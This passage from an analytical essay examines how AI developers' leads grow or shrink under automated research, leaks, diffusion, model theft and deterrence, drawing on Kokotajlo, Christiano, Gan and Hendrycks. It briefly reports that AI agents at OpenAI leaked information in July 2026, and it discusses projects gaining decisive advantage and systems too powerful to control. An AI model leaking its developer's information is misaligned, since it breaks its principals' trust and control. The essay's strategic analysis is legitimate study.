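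He expected leaks to speed up much less than research, because people would still behave much as they do now, in ordinary companies and governments. In his scenario the leading companies "go quiet", and leaks, spying and sales cut a one-year lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress, but at the speeds he assumed elsewhere they would equal only 5 to 50 years. To reach his own 30-year mark in six months, progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

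The comparison with countries is also weaker than it looks. A country 30 years ahead already has more advanced factories and ships and better-trained people, whereas an AI company with 30 years' worth of extra methods would still have to build things with those methods. Kokotajlo said he was not a historian and called his essay an argument by analogy.

### Christiano's replies

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought Kokotajlo's model left out trade. Companies use public discoveries, but they also pay to use each other's private ones, with money from selling their own. A project that refuses to sell its discoveries has less to spend on chips, energy and other people's technology, and it gives up a lot of money if those discoveries are valuable. Christiano also thought that AI progress depended more on computing power, energy and data than on a few brilliant people talking to one another.

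Kokotajlo replied that investors, a rich parent company or a government could support a hoarder for some years. Christiano's point becomes stronger if AI makes the economy grow very quickly, because successful sellers may within a year be much richer than the hoarder's backer. Kokotajlo accepted some of this, but noted that a government could tax the growing companies and spend the money on its own secret project.

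In a guest section of KatjaGrace's post, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which would make it as productive as $10 trillion of ordinary spending. AI projects have since become much bigger, and one that spends $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same level. A critic in the discussion objected that a project doesn't need to match the world economy if it can defeat the world's armies or steal what it needs. Christiano answered that an AI company would be better suited to producing things than to war, so governments would be more likely to seize its assets than it would be to seize theirs.

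The two men disagreed less about governments. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods if progress sped up. His doubts were about a small project inside a large economy, so they would not apply to a project large enough to need a great power's resources.

### What a tenfold speed-up does to a four-month lag

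Suppose two developers advance at the same pace, with the follower four months behind. If an "old month" is the progress each made in a month before automation, the gap is four old months. Now suppose AI takes over the leader's research and makes it ten times faster.

If the follower stays four months behind, it automates its own research four months after the leader does. By then, the follower has only reached the point where the leader began to speed up, and the leader has since made progress that would have taken 40 months at the old pace. The same four-month lag now represents ten times as much progress as before.

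Leaks reduce the gap. If they close a fixed share of it each month, then

monthly change in gap = leader's pace − follower's pace − leak rate × gap

The table uses a leak rate of 10% a month, starting when the leader speeds up.

| What the follower does | Leaks? | Gap after 4 months | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never automates | No | 40 | 112 |
| Never automates | Yes | 32 | 64 |
| Automates after 4 months | No | 40 | 40 |
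| Automates after 4 months | Yes | 32 | 15 |
| Automates after 1 month | No | 13 | 13 |
| Automates after 1 month | Yes | 9 | 4 |

In the last row, the gap returns within a year to four months of progress at the old pace, which the leader now makes in 12 days. On these numbers, the most damaging knowledge to leak is how to automate research, because it speeds up everything else the follower does.

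The tenfold figure may be too high for AI research as a whole. An AI engineer can write code faster than a person, but it still has to wait for training runs. If a project spends half its time on work that AI can take over and half waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast AI engineers would only double its speed. A four-month lag would then equal eight months of progress at the old pace, not 40.

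### Gan's model of a follower

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how long a leading country could pause before its rival caught up. He scores capability from 0 to 1 between the same two milestones as in his model of three racing companies. The leader again needs 18 months at full speed, and covers the second half of the scale in only the last three. The follower advances according to

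speed of follower = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B) ÷ φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

The first part is the follower's own research, which starts at speed a and grows with the follower's compute at the rate γ. It also grows with φ, because better models help with research. The second part is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap between the leader's capability, F, and the follower's, F_B. Gan sets δ at 10.6%. Diffusion stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

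Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind the leader and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up would take longer than the lag because the follower has been keeping pace largely by learning from the leader, and it would have less left to learn as the gap closed.

A simplified version without growth in compute makes this clearer. Suppose that the follower is 30 points behind and gains five points a month, one from its own research and four from diffusion. If it kept up that pace, it would catch a halted leader in six months. But diffusion falls in step with the gap:

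| Remaining gap | Own research | Diffusion | Total monthly pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 15 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Almost 0 | 1 | Almost 0 | About 1 |

In this version the catch-up time is ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u is the follower's rate of progress from diffusion divided by its rate of progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Here u is 4 and δ is 4/30, so catching up takes about 12 months.

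Catch-up time can also be shorter than the lag, as it was for the crystal maker Bicron, whose people brought most of the knowledge they needed with them. In Gan's model, by contrast, the follower gains knowledge gradually, and only while it is still behind.

### How much of Gan's result is an assumption?

The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo now leads. Gan calls them judgements and says his inputs do not estimate any country's abilities. He chose the follower's research speed and the diffusion rate to fit those two numbers.

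His most striking figure, that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, follows from his assumptions and doesn't measure how much Chinese companies learn from American ones. In the simpler version of his model, the same 12-month catch-up time implies a share of 94% if the follower is four months behind, 80% if it is six, and 58% if it is eight. The lags measured in 2026 cover that whole range, so the share could be anywhere from about 58% to 94%, even if the 12-month figure were right.

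Gan also tried followers that depend less on diffusion, keeping the lag at six months.

| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Own research speed, compared with the leader's | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months |
| None | 71% | 6.0 months |
| None | 100% (equal compute) | 4.4 months |

In the last row, the follower catches up in 4.4 months, less than the six-month lag, because compute has grown and the follower repeats the leader's progress with more computing power than the leader had at the time. Gan gave the follower equal compute in that row but also removed diffusion, so a follower with equal compute that could still learn from the leader would catch up even sooner.

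We can roughly check the 81% against how much compute followers have. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, using it equally well, would do its own research at about 32% of the leader's speed. That is between the second and third rows, with a catch-up time of eight or nine months. Its speed would fall to 13% only if it had less than a fiftieth of the leader's compute or used much worse methods. If the one-tenth estimate for Chinese companies is about right, Gan's main case probably overstates how much they depend on leaks.

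The model is still useful for comparing policies. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Gan left out the cost and feasibility of both. A government can't easily halve the flow of ideas, as Britain found, so secrecy isn't necessarily the better policy even though it has the larger effect in the model.

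### What changes when AI does the research?

If AI systems do most of the research, fewer people need to know how it is done. Bostrom pointed out that an AI has no disgruntled employees whom a rival could hire or bribe. A company might let only 20 people see a new training method, when the work would once have needed hundreds. But those 20 would know more than any engineer does today, and the AI agents doing the work can leak too, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

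A company can also withhold its best model from customers. Rivals then can't query the model to distil it, and nobody outside the company learns what it can do. Withholding matters more once a model can do research, because a rival that pays for access can use it to automate its own research without stealing anything. Kokotajlo hoped a leader could sell products without giving away the technology, an idea he credited to Wei Dai. That has worked for search engines, but distillation makes it much harder for AI.

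A company that withholds its best model loses revenue, as Christiano argued. Suppose a company pays for half of its compute by selling its best model. If it stops selling the model and can't borrow the difference, its research slows by 29% under Gan's square-root rule. Withholding would be worthwhile only if it slowed rivals by more than that, or if the company could earn most of the money by selling an older model. The company could easily accept the loss for a while if its unreleased model made research ten times faster, but not if the model made research only 20% faster.

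Withholding would also hide the size of the lead, so a government could find out only by inspecting the company or spying on it.

Stolen weights would also become much more valuable, because an automated researcher can help develop its own successor, whereas today's weights soon go out of date. In the tenfold example without leaks, suppose the follower is 40 old months behind after four months, then steals the leader's model and closes the whole gap. With a tenth of the leader's compute, the follower would then do research at about 3.2 times the old pace, compared with 10 times for the leader. The leader would need about six months to rebuild its lead, and a second theft could erase it again.

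Compute limits what a thief can do with a stolen automated researcher, since each copy needs chips to run on and more chips for its experiments. A small company that stole the weights would have too few chips to run many copies. A large state might already have enough, and it would also be the thief most able to get past the leader's security.

### What rivals may do when they learn of a lead

A rival that can't copy the leader may try to stop it. Bostrom expected governments to take over promising projects on their own territory, and thought that a powerful state might steal or destroy a foreign one.

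*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, develops this into a theory of deterrence. They argue that any great power would act to stop a rival that was approaching a decisive advantage. It could plant insiders to spoil the rival's training runs, launch cyberattacks on the power or cooling of a data centre, or bomb the building. If each state knows that the others can do this, none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the major powers.

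On this view a lead limits itself, because the bigger it looks, the more reason rivals have to attack. But the threat depends on rivals noticing in time, and a faster training method, unlike a nuclear launch, may leave no visible sign. If automated research can fit 40 months of progress into a four-month lead, rivals may have only a few weeks between clear signs of trouble and the point at which the leader can defend itself. Nobody has defined how much progress would justify an attack. Developers can also spread their work across many sites and keep backup copies, so bombing one data centre might start a war without slowing them much.

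A state that can't see its rival's progress, as in a race without spies, may act too early or too late. Hendrycks and his co-authors favour enough transparency for each side to see what the other is doing.

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years and did not use it to take over the world. Bostrom notes that Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated threatening or launching a first strike against the Soviet Union. The US government instead proposed putting nuclear technology under international control in 1946, but Stalin rejected the plan. Bostrom thought human leaders hold back for reasons that may not apply to an AI, including caution, moral limits and confusion about what would happen next. The American case is weak evidence even about how people would use such a lead, because the United States had few bombs in those years and could not be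 sure of winning quickly.

### Should a country try to stay ahead?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should keep a clear lead over China. He expected automated AI researchers to compress a decade of progress in methods into a year or less. He wanted a lead of a year or two instead of a month or two, so that the leader could slow down for safety at the critical time. He thought AI companies protected their most important secrets so badly that they were giving them away, and he wanted security that could stop a hostile state. He expected the government to end up running the main project.

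Anthropic has put more weight on chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that if China could not get millions of advanced chips, the United States and its allies might be the only ones with the most powerful models, at least for a time. He added that a temporary lead might become lasting, because AI can help build better AI. This is Bostrom's argument about the crossover, applied to export policy. It fits the evidence on compute better than a plan that relies on secrecy. However, Anthropic gains commercially when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips. Jensen Huang has argued that the controls mainly encourage China to develop its own chips, but he also has a commercial interest, because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips being restricted.

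*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the race to superintelligence is dangerous for the same reason that a lead seems worth having. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, then racing towards it gives rivals a strong reason to attack, and a system that powerful would be very hard for its developers to control. The argument is weaker against a leader that wants only a modest lead and can convince others of this, but it is hard to see how a leader could prove that it would stop.

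Gan's simulations illustrate how hard it is to use a lead well. In his main scenario, a full-speed race between two countries carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, a number he took largely from the AI Futures Project's scenario. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months to do safety research, the chance falls to 29%. If the leader instead continues under a strict monthly risk limit, the chance rises to 97%, because it slows down late in the takeoff and the follower, which takes fewer precautions, catches up. These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other.

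A pause erodes the lead even when both sides agree to it. In Gan's model, each country keeps adding chips while its AI stays at the same level, so either could advance faster if it cheated. The follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated after one year, and 5.7 months after two. The gap between their AIs would be the same after two years, but the leader would have less than half as long to react.
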